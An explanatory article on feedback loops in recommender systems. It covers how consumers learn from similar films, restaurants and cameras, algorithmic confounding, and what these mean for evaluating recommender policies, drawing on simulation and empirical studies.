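# Feedback Loops Between Recommendations and Consumer Beliefs, and the Evaluation of Recommender Policies

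## Two feedback loops in recommendation

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Netflix uses one for films, Spotify for music, and Amazon for nearly everything it sells. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, cite a 2013 McKinsey article for the estimate that recommendations accounted for 75% of the films people watched on Netflix and 35% of page views on Amazon.

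A platform's *recommender policy* is the rule it uses to decide which goods to show to whom, including any boost for particular goods, such as extra prominence for films the platform produced itself. Companies routinely compare policies, and regulators have begun to ask whether some harm consumers. A recommendation affects more than the person's immediate choice. It gives the person new experience and the platform new data, and both affect later recommendations and choices. These lasting effects complicate the obvious way to test a policy, which is to switch some people to a different one and see what they consume.

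### One viewer and one film

Suppose a viewer who rarely watches action films sees *John Wick* in the top row of a film site. She watches it and likes it more than she expected.

She now knows what she thinks of *John Wick*. She also has a better idea of what she would think of *The Equalizer*, a similar film, but hardly any better idea of what she would think of *Lady Bird*. The next time *The Equalizer* comes up, on the site or in conversation with a friend, she is more likely to choose it. Meanwhile, the platform has recorded that she gave *John Wick* four and a half stars, along with the date. When the platform next updates its software, that record will change the software's estimate of her taste and, very slightly, its estimates for other people.

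A film, like a restaurant meal, is an *experience good*, meaning that a person fully learns its value only by consuming it. The *match value* of a film is how much it is worth to a particular person, so *John Wick* can have a high match value for a viewer and a low one for her brother. Before she watches it, she has only a *belief* about its match value, which consists of what she expects and how uncertain she is. Two people may both expect to give a sequel four stars, but someone who has seen the earlier films will be much less uncertain than someone who just likes the poster.

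Watching *John Wick* changes both her expectation of *The Equalizer* and her uncertainty about it. This is an *informational spillover*, a change in beliefs about one good that comes from learning about a similar good. Her expectation can go up or down, depending on whether she enjoyed *John Wick*. Her uncertainty should fall either way, since she learns something about thrillers even from one she dislikes.

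The recommendation had two separate effects. If she had never heard of the film, seeing it on the screen gave her a chance to choose it that she would not otherwise have had. This effect is *exposure*, which means bringing a good to a person's attention, apart from anything the person learns about its quality. The recommendation also gave her information about match value, because the film appeared under a heading like "top picks for you", perhaps with a predicted rating beside it. A recommendation can also make it easier to find out more, because the trailer and synopsis are one click away. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) designed a field experiment around the difference between exposure and information in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, which they later revised under the title *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*.

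Economists who model recommenders disagree about what a recommendation does. Some assume it only makes people consider a good, while others treat it as a message about match value. The distinction is less important for the spillover, because even a recommendation that carried no information, such as a poster shown at random, would start the viewer's learning if it got her to watch the film.

### How the platform arrives at its prediction

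MovieLens, where Aridor and colleagues ran their experiment, is a convenient example because its methods are public. It is a noncommercial site, started in 1997 and run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. It does not stream films, so people rate films they have seen elsewhere. The site then predicts how they would rate others and shows the eight most promising in the top row.

The predictions come from past ratings, so nobody has to describe what the films are about. One standard method compares films with each other. If people who rated *John Wick* highly also tended to rate *The Equalizer* highly, the software treats the two as neighbours and uses a viewer's rating of one to predict her rating of the other. Another method gives every viewer and every film a short list of numbers, which loosely represent the viewer's tastes and the film's traits. The software adjusts the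 numbers until combining a viewer's list with a film's list roughly reproduces the ratings already in the database. It then combines the lists in the same way to predict her ratings of films she has not rated.

Fitting those numbers is called training, and platforms repeat it as new data comes in. Many platforms have no star ratings, so they train on clicks and viewing instead. Their software therefore predicts what a person will select rather than how she will rate it afterwards.

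The line of data about *John Wick* is partly evidence of the viewer's taste, but she watched the film because the site put it in the top row. Had the site put a different film there, the database would have a different line. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) named this problem *algorithmic confounding* in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. It occurs when a platform trains or judges a recommender on behaviour that the platform's earlier recommendations influenced. The platform cannot easily tell which choices reflect a viewer's preferences and which reflect a film's placement in the top row.

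### The two loops side by side

The viewer's learning and the platform's retraining start from the same event, and both affect later consumption. The viewer's learning is the *consumer-side loop*.

| | Consumer-side loop | Algorithmic confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | The platform recommends a film and the viewer watches it | The platform recommends a film and the viewer watches it |
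| What changes | Her beliefs about similar films | The data on which the platform trains its software |
| What follows | She makes different choices later, with or without a recommendation | The software makes different recommendations later |
| Where the change is stored | One person's mind | A model that serves every user |
| Whom it reaches | The viewer, and whoever she talks to | Everyone on the platform, including people who never saw the film |

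Most of the practical differences between the two loops come from where their effects are stored. If a company dislikes how its model has changed, it can restore last month's version, or discard the suspect data and retrain, but it can't reset what a viewer believes. She will still have her opinion of *John Wick* after the platform changes its policy or she moves to a competitor.

The platform also has everything it has logged but no data on her beliefs. It records that she skipped *The Equalizer*, but not whether she did so because she expected to hate it or because she had no idea what to expect. These two reasons call for different recommendations. In related work on social media, *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes a single loop that runs from what people engage with, to what the platform shows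 them, to what they think, and back to what they engage with. The algorithm sets only the step from engagement to what people see. The other steps depend on human psychology and everything else in people's lives, so they are much harder to change by redesigning the software.

In practice the two loops interact. Now that the viewer is more willing to watch thrillers, she watches more of them, the model retrained on her viewing record recommends more, and she learns more about thrillers by watching those. Researchers have mostly studied the loops separately. Chaney and colleagues simulated a recommender that retrains repeatedly, but their simulated users have fixed preferences and learn nothing about one item from consuming another. In the simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, users do learn from similar items, but the recommender knows from the start how much each item appeals to people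 in general and doesn't need to retrain. Each simplification is reasonable for studying one loop but excludes the other.

### Where the consumer's loop comes from

Concern about algorithmic confounding is recent, but the idea that people learn about goods by buying them is much older. In "Information and Consumer Behavior" (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose qualities a consumer can determine before purchase, from experience goods, whose qualities the consumer has to buy the good to discover. Clothing is a typical search good, and a haircut is a typical experience good. Economists now tend to treat the distinction as a matter of degree, as it clearly is for films, since a trailer reveals something about the film in advance.

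Nelson's distinction raised the question of how people choose among goods they cannot judge in advance, and how their choices change as they try them. *Learning Models* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2013) traces the marketing literature on this question back to two papers from 1988. Roberts and Urban modelled consumers who dislike risk and think only about the present purchase. They will pay extra for a familiar brand because an unfamiliar one might disappoint. Eckstein, Horsky and Raban modelled consumers who don't mind risk but do plan ahead, and who will pay extra for an unfamiliar brand because they learn by trying it whether to buy it again. In 1996 Erdem and Keane put both motives into one model and added advertising as another source of information.

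Uncertainty can repel or attract a consumer, which matters for the consumer-side loop. Aridor and colleagues, in the MovieLens paper, assume that viewers dislike uncertainty and choose whatever looks best now. Becoming more certain about *The Equalizer* makes it more appealing to such a viewer, other things equal. A viewer who watches films partly to explore might instead find it less appealing, because after seeing one film about a retired killer she expects to discover less from the next. Data are needed to determine which kind of viewer is more common.

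The older models also differ from the film case in that they mostly concern products people buy repeatedly, such as detergent. A detergent may work on one stain and fail on another, so consumers learn about a brand gradually and use that knowledge when deciding whether to buy it again. In the MovieLens framework, people watch a film once and then know its match value, so what they learn can only help them choose other films. Later marketing researchers extended their models to learning across related products, which *Empirical Models of Learning Dynamics* (Ching, Erdem and Keane, 2015) calls "correlated learning" or "information spillovers". This is a refinement in models of detergent purchases, but it is the only kind of learning that can inform later choices in the film framework.

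### What an evaluation would have to cover

A *static evaluation* of a policy measures only its immediate effect. For example, the platform changes the top row of recommendations, and researchers count what people watch from it. A *dynamic evaluation* measures the effect over time, including effects from changes in consumers' beliefs and from retraining the recommender. Static evaluations are cheaper and quicker, and they give the right answer when both feedback loops are weak. Testing how well a recommender predicts ratings set aside for the test is narrower still, because it leaves out even people's immediate response to the recommendations.

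Aridor and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that an evaluation has to account for both feedback loops. Other researchers had already argued for monitoring how recommendations affect training data. Aridor and colleagues add "an analogous feedback loop on the consumer side", in which recommendations change what people consume now, and that consumption makes them less uncertain about similar goods and so more likely to consume those goods later. They think this is especially important when a firm optimises its recommendations for its own profit as well as, or instead of, the consumer's benefit.

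*Steering* means recommending goods more than suits the consumer because they benefit the platform. In *The paradox of platform recommendations*, Pires et al. (2025) class it as strategic bias and distinguish it from design bias, which can arise on any platform from the choice of filtering method. A platform that steers chooses what its customers will learn about. If it keeps putting its own thrillers in the top row, a viewer becomes fairly sure what those thrillers are like but remains unsure about the rest of the catalogue, and she may then keep choosing them unprompted. If a regulator bans the promotion, viewing figures may barely change over the next month because the promotion has already shaped viewers' beliefs, so a small change would not show that it had no effect.

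However, if the platform's thrillers are bad, viewers learn that too, and the loop works against the platform. People who suspect that a platform is steering them may also stop treating its recommendations as information, although they will still learn from whatever they watch. Aridor and colleagues did not test the claim about profit. They chose MovieLens because it has nothing to sell, which makes the experiment cleaner but means that any conclusion about commercial platforms is an extrapolation.

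For the consumer-side loop in general, the evidence would have to establish several links:

1. Recommending a good makes people more likely to consume it, and more so than exposure alone does.
2. People consume more of the goods from which they expect more, and less of the goods about which they are uncertain.
3. A recommendation changes beliefs about the recommended good, reducing uncertainty and bringing expectations closer to the platform's prediction.
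4. People hold similar beliefs about similar goods.
5. Consuming a good reduces uncertainty about similar goods more than about dissimilar ones.
6. People then consume those similar goods more, or less, *because* their beliefs have changed.

Aridor and colleagues stated hypotheses that correspond to the first five links. They also asked whether a recommendation itself has spillovers before anyone consumes anything. They arrive at the sixth link by combining others. The third is the only link the loop could work without, because exposure is enough to get someone watching.

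Evidence for each link separately would still not show that the whole loop exists. When Stray and colleagues reviewed research on recommenders and political opinion, they found some evidence for every step of their loop, but the studies had measured different things in different settings, and together they did not show that the steps form a loop.

The sixth link is also the hardest to establish from ordinary platform data. A person who watches *John Wick* in March and *The Equalizer* in April may have learned something in March, but she may just as well have liked action films all along or fallen into a habit. All three explanations predict the same viewing record. In the 2013 survey, Ching and colleagues call separating learning from habit one of the main unsolved problems in their field, and they propose, among other remedies, measuring people's expectations directly.

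## A simulated film viewer who learns from each film

Eli Pariser coined the term *filter bubble* for the worry that personalised software cuts people off from anything unlike what they already see. *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) looked for this effect in rating histories from MovieLens, a film recommendation site the researchers run. The films people rated became more alike over time, but more so among users who ignored the site's recommendations than among users who followed them.

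GroupLens (2014), the research group behind the site, explains the comparison in a blog post. The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings, which the site asks of newcomers, and ratings from the next three months, when people may have been rating films they saw before joining. They divided the rest into blocks of ten ratings and used a database of descriptive tags to measure how similar the films were. Followers had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and ignorers had never taken any. GroupLens concluded that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences".

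Nobody assigned users to the two groups, so the followers may have been more curious people. Even the ignorers were using a site that displayed recommendations. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Ge et al. divided online shoppers in the same way and found that the followers saw a less diverse set of products than the ignorers.

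A service with no recommender is a better place to look for narrowing without an algorithm. Kakiuchi, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of Selective Exposure to Viewing Contents Diversity*, studied AbemaTV, a Japanese streaming service with scheduled channels like ordinary television. They took 891 regular viewers who had signed up on one of two days in 2017, when the service was showing matches by a young star of shogi (Japanese chess), and compared ten programmes from early in each person's viewing with the last ten. The average distance between pairs of programmes, the kind of measure Nguyen and colleagues had used, fell from 0.506 to 0.475. But when they sorted all the programmes into 20 clusters and measured how evenly each person's viewing was spread across them, diversity rose from 0.381 to 0.436. People were apparently visiting more areas but choosing more closely related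 programmes within each. So people's viewing does narrow in one sense without an algorithm, but whether it narrows overall depends on how finely one sorts the programmes.

One possible reason people's choices narrow even without a recommender is that their interests change. According to *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), whether a person's interests narrow depends on their own internal dynamics, and a recommender can only slow or speed up that process. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, by contrast, Aridor and colleagues model people with fixed tastes whose choices narrow only because of what they learn.

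### How the viewer chooses and learns

In the model, each film has a fixed value to each viewer, made up of a personal part and a common part:

value of film *n* to viewer *i* = *v*ᵢₙ + β*v*ₙ

The common part, *v*ₙ, is how much people in general value the film, and *v*ᵢₙ is how far this viewer's valuation differs from theirs. The number β sets the weight of the common part. If β is 0, other people's ratings don't help predict hers, and if β is large, everyone has nearly the same taste.

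The viewer's belief about each film is a normal distribution (a bell curve), whose mean is the value she expects and whose variance measures her uncertainty. The films are arranged in a circle, which Aridor and colleagues don't intend as a realistic picture of how films relate. The correlation between the values of two films is ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of steps between them. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for films two steps apart and 0.125 for films three steps apart. If ρ is 0, watching one film teaches her nothing about any other.

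The viewer watches one new film at a time and then knows exactly what it was worth to her. She always picks the film with the highest *certainty equivalent*, which is the guaranteed value she would accept in exchange for a film she is unsure about. For normal beliefs and the standard form of risk aversion in the model, this is:

certainty equivalent = mean − ½ × γ × variance

The number γ measures her risk aversion. If γ is 0, she considers only the mean. If γ is 2, a film with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 has a certainty equivalent of 2, so she would prefer a film sure to be worth 2.1 over it. The simulation doesn't include negative values of γ, which would describe someone who seeks out uncertainty.

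Now suppose she watches her first film. Her beliefs about another film *d* steps away change as follows, where σ² is the variance she started with for every film:

new mean = old mean + ρᵈ × (what the first film was worth − what she expected of it)

new variance = σ² × (1 − ρ²ᵈ)

After several films she has to weigh the evidence jointly, because two similar films teach her less than twice as much as one. Let *c* be the list of values of the films she has watched, *a* what she originally expected of those films, and *m* what she originally expected of the rest. Let *A* be the table of covariances (correlations scaled by the variances) among the watched films, *B* the table between unwatched and watched films, and *C* the table among the unwatched films. Then:

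new means = *m* + *BA*⁻¹(*c* − *a*)

new covariances = *C* − *BA*⁻¹*B*ᵀ

The values *c* appear only in the formula for the means. How much she enjoys a film therefore affects what she expects of similar films, but her uncertainty about them falls by the same amount whether the film was good or bad.

### An example with four films

Aridor and colleagues illustrate this with a circle of four films, numbered 0 to 3. Films 1 and 3 are next to film 0, and film 2 is opposite it. The viewer expects a value of 0 from every film, with a variance of 1, and ρ is 0.5. Since all four films look the same to her, she picks film 0 arbitrarily.

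| | Films 1 and 3 | Film 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Mean if film 0 was worth 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Mean if film 0 was worth −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Variance at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Variance after film 0, in either case | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

If she liked film 0, its neighbours have both the higher mean and the lower variance, so she watches one of them next, no matter how risk-averse she is.

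If she disliked film 0, its neighbours have a lower mean than film 2 but still have a lower variance. Their certainty equivalent is −0.25 − 0.375γ, and that of film 2 is −0.125 − 0.469γ. The two are equal when γ is 4/3. A viewer with a γ of 1 gets −0.625 for the neighbours and −0.594 for film 2, so she chooses film 2, on the opposite side of the circle. A viewer with a γ of 2 gets −1.000 and −1.063, so she chooses a neighbour of the film she disliked, because its lower variance outweighs its lower mean.

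The threshold is proportional to how bad the film was. If film 0 is worth −*k*, the same comparison gives a threshold of 2*k* / (ρ(1 + ρ)). If film 0 were worth −2, she would stay nearby only if her γ were above 5.3. The most risk-averse viewers in the full simulation have a γ of 5, so in this example risk aversion keeps people near mediocre films but not near one that bad.

The requirement that she watch something also matters. After a disappointing film 0, every remaining film has a negative certainty equivalent, so she would stop watching if an evening doing something else were worth 0 to her.

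### What happens over twenty films

With more films, Aridor and colleagues could not easily solve for the viewer's behaviour on paper, so they simulated it. Each viewer makes 20 choices from 200 films under one of three conditions. With *no recommendation*, she relies only on her own beliefs and experience. With *recommendation*, the recommender has her initial beliefs and the common part of every film's value, but not the personal part. She chooses as she would if she saw the common parts and updated her beliefs herself. With *full information*, the recommender has every film's exact value to her and always recommends the best one left.

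The authors simulated 100 populations of 100 viewers for each of the 900 combinations of five levels of risk aversion, five values of σ, six of ρ and six of β. When they report the effect of one setting, they average over the others, so the size of an effect depends partly on which values they included, and its direction is more informative. They also tried catalogues of 100 and 500 films and got similar results.

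The first finding reproduces the MovieLens puzzle. Without recommendations, the distance between a viewer's consecutive films tended to shrink over time. Recommendations reduced this narrowing, and under full information the distance grew. Higher correlation and higher risk aversion both strengthened the narrowing. When ρ was 0, the three conditions looked identical and no viewers narrowed their choices, so the effect comes from learning about similar films. Viewers without recommendations clustered their choices too much, but some clustering is sensible because good films tend to be near other good films. Fully informed viewers also chose more similar films when ρ was above 0.

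The second finding is that when similar films had correlated values, the diversity of all 20 films fell in all three conditions, and it fell most without recommendations. Diversity here is the average distance between every pair of films.

Third, recommendations raised welfare, meaning the average value of the films a viewer watched, but the gain shrank as ρ rose. When similar films really are alike, viewers can learn a lot from their own viewing and need the recommender less.

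The fourth finding is that diversity and welfare are poor proxies for each other. Among risk-neutral viewers without recommendations, those with the most varied viewing did worst, because they kept choosing films they disliked and then switching to something different. Among highly risk-averse viewers without recommendations, diversity and welfare were uncorrelated. With recommendations, the correlation was zero for risk-neutral viewers and positive for highly risk-averse ones, because the extra information helped the latter explore. A platform that rewarded its recommender for diversity could therefore be helping some viewers and doing nothing for others.

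The fifth finding concerns the overlap between viewers, measured as the number of films two viewers had both watched divided by the number that either had watched. Overlap was highest with recommendations and lowest without them, because recommendations gave everyone the same information about the common values and so led them to choose films from the same parts of the circle. Aridor and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off: recommendations make each person's viewing more varied but different people's viewing more alike. Chaney and colleagues also found that recommenders make users more alike, but in their simulation the cause was retraining. Some overlap is desirable. Fully informed viewers also became more alike as β rose, because they did in fact like the same films.

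### Judging a recommendation by what it changes

Recommenders are usually judged by how accurately they predict ratings. Aridor and colleagues use their model to explain why an accurate recommendation can still be useless. A viewer who has just loved *John Wick* will probably love *John Wick: Chapter Two*, so a good predictor ranks the sequel first for her. But she can guess for herself that she would like it, and she may well have watched it without the recommendation.

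The authors propose judging a recommendation by its marginal value, meaning how much better off the viewer is than she would have been without it. If she would watch the sequel unprompted and give it four stars, recommending it gains nothing. Recommending *Lady Bird*, which she would give four and a half stars, gains half a star if she takes the advice. On another evening, after a dull thriller, she might be about to watch another thriller that she would give two stars. Recommending a film she would give only three and a half stars is then worthwhile, because it gains a star and a half.

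To calculate this, a platform has to predict what she would do without its help. The authors say it should collect data on what people believe about films they haven't seen, how those beliefs change after each film, and how risk-averse people are. They add that the films people consider similar are not always the ones the platform's software groups together, so the platform can't assume that watching one film in a group changes what people believe about the others.

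Other researchers had already proposed rewarding recommendations for being unexpected as well as useful. Some measured unexpectedness by how much a film differed from the films the recommender knew a viewer liked. This measure requires no data on beliefs, but a viewer may already be planning to watch a film that is quite unlike her favourites.

Marginal value, as described, concerns only the next film. Watching *Lady Bird* would also teach the viewer something about similar films, which would affect her unprompted choices for some time. A recommendation that gains nothing today could therefore have value later. A dynamic version of the measure would have to compare two whole sequences of films, only one of which the viewer actually watches.

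### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulation shows that learning about similar films is enough to produce the MovieLens pattern, but not that MovieLens users narrowed for this reason. The simulated viewers start with no experience. Nguyen and colleagues left out everyone's first few months on the site, and many of the people they studied must have seen hundreds of films by then and would have had less left to learn.

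The simulated viewer is also myopic, meaning that she never chooses a film for what it might teach her. Bardhi and Callander's *Learning in a Correlated World* surveys models of choice among options with correlated values, and in some of these models people do plan ahead. Wong (2025), in *Forward-looking experimentation of correlated alternatives*, shows that someone who can explore new options or return to an old one does best to keep exploring until the current option is sufficiently worse than the best one so far, and then return to that one for good. More patient people explore faster and tolerate larger disappointments before going back.

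Films fit this model imperfectly, because the pleasure of a film is mostly in the first viewing. A viewer who planned ahead would have to return to films like her favourite rather than to the favourite itself. She would probably watch widely at first and narrow later, and her rating history could look much like those on MovieLens. But she would narrow because she had finished exploring, whereas the myopic viewer's narrowing is partly a mistake that a recommender can correct.

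Real people may not update their beliefs as precisely as the formulas require. Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, asked people in a laboratory task to choose repeatedly among three fictitious airlines on a series of routes. Each flight was either on time or delayed, and an airline's performance on one route was an imperfect guide to its performance on the next. Participants carried over what they had learned, choosing better airlines at the start of later routes. But in the model that best predicted their choices, people relied on one random draw from their beliefs about the airlines instead of considering the full range of possibilities. If film viewers are similar, the assumption that expectations spill over from one film to another is fairly safe. The penalty for variance is more doubtful, because it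 requires people to keep accurate track of their own uncertainty.

The simulated viewer also learns how much she liked a film, but not why. *Space Exploration* (Morozov, 2026) gives the example of a motorcyclist who finds a 600 cc bike slow and so knows to try a more powerful 1000 cc model next. In the four-film example, by contrast, a disappointing film lowers the viewer's expectations equally for the films on either side of it.

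Aridor and colleagues simulated only a recommender that always tells the truth. Suppose instead that a platform exaggerates the value of its own film, and the viewer believes it but doesn't change what she expects of other films. Under the updating rule, what she learns about the film's neighbours depends on the gap between what the film was worth and what she expected of it. The exaggeration raised her expectation, so after watching the film she expects less of its neighbours than she would have if the platform had been honest. But the platform has still decided which part of the circle she knows about, and a sufficiently risk-averse viewer may stay there anyway. Exaggerations about films she hasn't watched can also persist, because nothing has corrected them.

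The recommender is also given the common values from the start, whereas a real platform has to infer them from what people watch. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, simulated both situations with 1,000 users who each consumed one item per round for 100 rounds. An item's value to a user was its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite genre, and users had only a rough idea of either. When the recommender revealed every item's true quality, users' average genres moved closer together and each user consumed a wider range of genres, which matches the trade-off in the earlier simulation. When the recommender used past consumption, users still became more alike, but each person's range hardly changed. The recommender favoured mainstream items because they had the most consumers, which made them even more popular. The good side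 of the trade-off, that recommendations broaden each person's viewing, may therefore depend on the recommender having more information than a real one does.

Anwar and colleagues did not include the consumer's side of the loop, since their users learn nothing about one item by consuming another. This probably explains a second difference between the simulations. Their users who knew every item's true quality and genre consumed a narrower range than users with no recommendations, because they could find good items close to their own tastes. Full information widened the range in the simulation by Aridor and colleagues, where viewers without it stayed too close to the first films they liked.

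## Restaurant customers and camera shoppers: learning from similar goods

The simulation assumed that film viewers learn from similar films and avoid uncertainty. Records of what real people bought and looked at support the assumption about learning fairly well, but they cast doubt on the one about avoiding uncertainty, at least for takeaway food.

### Trying a new restaurant

Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, studied orders placed through Deliveroo, a food-delivery service. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, which evidently uses the same data, describes 1,613,968 orders that 195,333 customers placed with 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities in February and March 2018, or about eight orders per customer.

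Schulz and colleagues counted a customer's first order from a restaurant as exploration. They couldn't ask customers how uncertain they were about each restaurant, so they estimated this from the spread of its ratings, compared with other restaurants serving the same cuisine. If one Thai restaurant gets only fours and another gets a mixture of threes and fives, the second is the more uncertain choice. After allowing for differences in average rating, customers trying somewhere new favoured the more uncertain restaurants.

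The authors then compared several models of how customers learn. In the simplest, customers learn about each restaurant separately, so a good curry at one place doesn't change what they expect from the place next door. In the other kind, a *Gaussian process*, customers expect restaurants with similar features, such as price and delivery time, to be similarly good. The simulated film viewers had the same kind of beliefs, but judged similarity by position on a circle instead of by several features. Aridor and colleagues also use a Gaussian process in their MovieLens model.

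The models also differed in how customers choose. Some customers simply pick the restaurant with the highest expected value. Others pick the one with the highest score on this formula:

score = expected value + β × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the customer's uncertainty, and β is the size of the bonus she gives to restaurants she is unsure about. The model that combined learning from similar restaurants with an uncertainty bonus predicted customers' choices best.

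The spread of ratings is an imperfect measure of a customer's uncertainty, because it reflects how much other customers disagree, not how much this customer knows. A restaurant with mixed ratings may serve something unusual that some people love, and a customer who expects to be one of them faces little uncertainty. Uncertainty can also raise expectations. *Joint effect of uncertainty-of-outcome and calorie content on food preference* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants tended to prefer uncertain food options, especially low-calorie ones, because they expected them to taste better. If Deliveroo customers are similar, part of the apparent bonus for uncertainty is a higher expected value.

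### Why the direction matters

Suppose the four films from the earlier example are four restaurants. The customer starts with the same beliefs as the viewer, orders from one restaurant, and finds the meal worth 0, as she expected. Her expectations of the other three don't change, but her uncertainty falls more for the two neighbours than for the restaurant on the opposite side.

She now prefers a neighbouring restaurant if she dislikes uncertainty, or the restaurant opposite if uncertainty attracts her. She has learned the same thing either way, but a platform that promoted the first restaurant has made similar restaurants more tempting to her in the former case and less tempting in the latter.

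Even an uncertainty-seeking customer will return to the neighbours if her first meal is good enough, because it raises her expectations of them more than of the restaurant opposite. The table shows how good that meal has to be if meals are on average as good as she expects and the penalty γ and the bonus β are both set to 1 for illustration.

| Attitude to uncertainty | She tries a neighbour next if the first meal was worth more than | How often that happens |
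|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it (γ = 1) | −0.375 | 65% |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 50% |
| Likes it (β = 1) | 0.41 | 34% |

If customers like uncertainty, promoting a good helps similar goods only when the promoted good turns out clearly better than expected. An evaluation that assumes customers dislike uncertainty could get the sign of this spillover wrong.

Laboratory studies have not fully settled which attitude is more common. In 2012, *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* described mixed evidence that people explore what they are unsure about. Later work gives more support for exploration. In *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, Spektor and Wulff analysed more than a million decisions by over 2,500 people about what to look at before choosing, and concluded that people search in ways that reduce their uncertainty. In *Human exploration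 strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, uncertainty was the best predictor of which of two options participants explored, although they sometimes avoided it.

In Spektor and Wulff's task, participants could look without committing to anything. A Deliveroo customer has to pay for dinner, but if she likes it she can order it again for years. She might dislike uncertainty about tonight's meal and still try an unfamiliar restaurant to find out whether she likes it. A film viewer has less to gain from finding a film she likes, since she will probably watch it only once. The Deliveroo result makes uncertainty aversion a risky default assumption, particularly for platforms where people buy the same things repeatedly, but it doesn't show that film viewers like uncertainty.

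### Shoppers who jump away from a bad camera

Hodgson and Lewis (2025), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, studied people shopping online for digital cameras. The shoppers learned by looking at products, before they bought or used any. The data can therefore show whether people generalise across similar goods, but not whether using one camera changes what they buy later.

An earlier draft, Hodgson and Lewis (2020), illustrates the idea with a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive camera. The shopper knows the prices but has to look at a camera to find out how much she would like it. She starts with the expensive one because she expects higher-priced cameras to be better value. If she doesn't generalise, she always looks at the mid-priced camera next and the cheap one last, and what she finds affects only when she stops. If she does generalise, a very disappointing expensive camera makes her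 doubt the mid-priced one too, and she goes straight to the cheap one. Her search is then *path dependent*, meaning that what she finds early on changes where she looks next.

The data covered 967 people who shopped for cameras across different retailers and review sites between August and December 2010. The authors described each of the 357 cameras by its price, zoom, resolution and display size. On average, people viewed between five and six cameras. They looked at a wide range at first and then concentrated on cameras similar to the one they eventually bought.

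That narrowing is consistent with learning, but it is weak evidence by itself, since anyone might check a few close alternatives before paying. Hodgson and Lewis therefore looked at what shoppers did after seeing a surprisingly bad camera. They identified cameras that viewers bought less often than expected from the specifications, presumably because of a flaw not listed there. If shoppers generalise, seeing one of these cameras should put them off similar ones.

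After viewing a camera that was one standard deviation less popular than its specifications implied, shoppers made a bigger jump to the next camera on all four attributes. The increase was more than a tenth of the average jump for each attribute. Shoppers also remained further from the less popular camera two and three cameras later.

### How the camera model works

The draft divides the value of a camera to a shopper into three parts:

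value of camera *j* to shopper *i* = *m*ᵢ(*X*ⱼ) + ξⱼ + εᵢⱼ

*X*ⱼ stands for the camera's specifications, and *m*ᵢ(*X*ⱼ) is how much this shopper likes cameras with those specifications. Similar cameras have similar values of *m*. The second part, ξⱼ, covers merits and flaws that everyone notices but that don't extend to similar cameras, such as a badly placed button. The last part, εᵢⱼ, is this shopper's personal reaction to this particular camera.

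The shopper sees only how much she likes a camera overall, so if one with a large zoom disappoints her, she can't tell whether she dislikes large zooms or just that camera. She updates her beliefs much as the film viewers did, but gives each surprise less weight because part of it may be specific to that camera. Under the draft's estimates, a first camera that is 10 units better than expected raises her expectation of another with identical specifications by about 4 units.

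The camera shopper decides what to look at next by comparing each camera with the best one she has seen so far. If the best so far is worth 10 to her, she gains nothing by looking at a camera that is certain to be worth 10. Looking at one that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14 gains her 2 on average, ignoring the effort of looking, because she can go back to the earlier camera if the new one turns out to be worth 6. Other things equal, she therefore prefers to look at cameras she is less certain about, even though she has no taste for risk. Hodgson and Lewis built this into the model, so their results aren't further evidence that people like uncertainty.

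To estimate the model, the researchers calculated how likely each shopper's sequence of views and final purchase would be under different parameter values. They couldn't observe how much a shopper liked each camera she viewed, so they averaged over many simulated values of her liking. They then used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that samples possible parameter values and draws those that fit the data better more often.

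Different parts of the data determine different parameters. The cameras people view first show what they expect before searching. How often viewers buy a camera shows its ξ, and the jumps after surprisingly good or bad cameras show how far shoppers generalise. A version estimated without generalisation couldn't reproduce the jumps.

The shopper in the draft plans only one camera ahead. Hodgson and Lewis's published version is catalogued under approximate dynamic programming and neural networks. Researchers use these methods to approximate longer plans, so shoppers in the published version may plan further ahead.

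According to the published version, shoppers' welfare would be 12% lower if they couldn't learn about one camera from another. The draft also gives 12%, which it defines as the fall in the value of the camera a shopper ends up with if she looks at the same number of cameras as before. She would have to look at about 25% more cameras to make up the difference. When she could decide when to stop, her welfare after search costs fell by only 5.6%, because she made up for part of the loss by searching longer. A shopper who generalised too much, believing every camera was equally informative about every other, did as badly as one who didn't generalise at all.

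### When an accurate recommendation does harm

In the draft, Hodgson and Lewis simulate a recommendation by accurately showing shoppers, before they start searching, how much they would like one camera. Shoppers must still incur the usual search cost to buy that camera, so the recommendation affects them only through what they learn.

Shoppers generalise from one camera to similar ones, so an *unrepresentative* camera, one much better or worse than its specifications suggest, can lead them to search the wrong part of the market. Suppose a shopper would be happiest with a compact camera, but the site shows her a compact with an unusually bad screen. She lowers her opinion of compacts in general and looks at other types instead. If she didn't generalise, she would still look at the remaining cameras in the same order.

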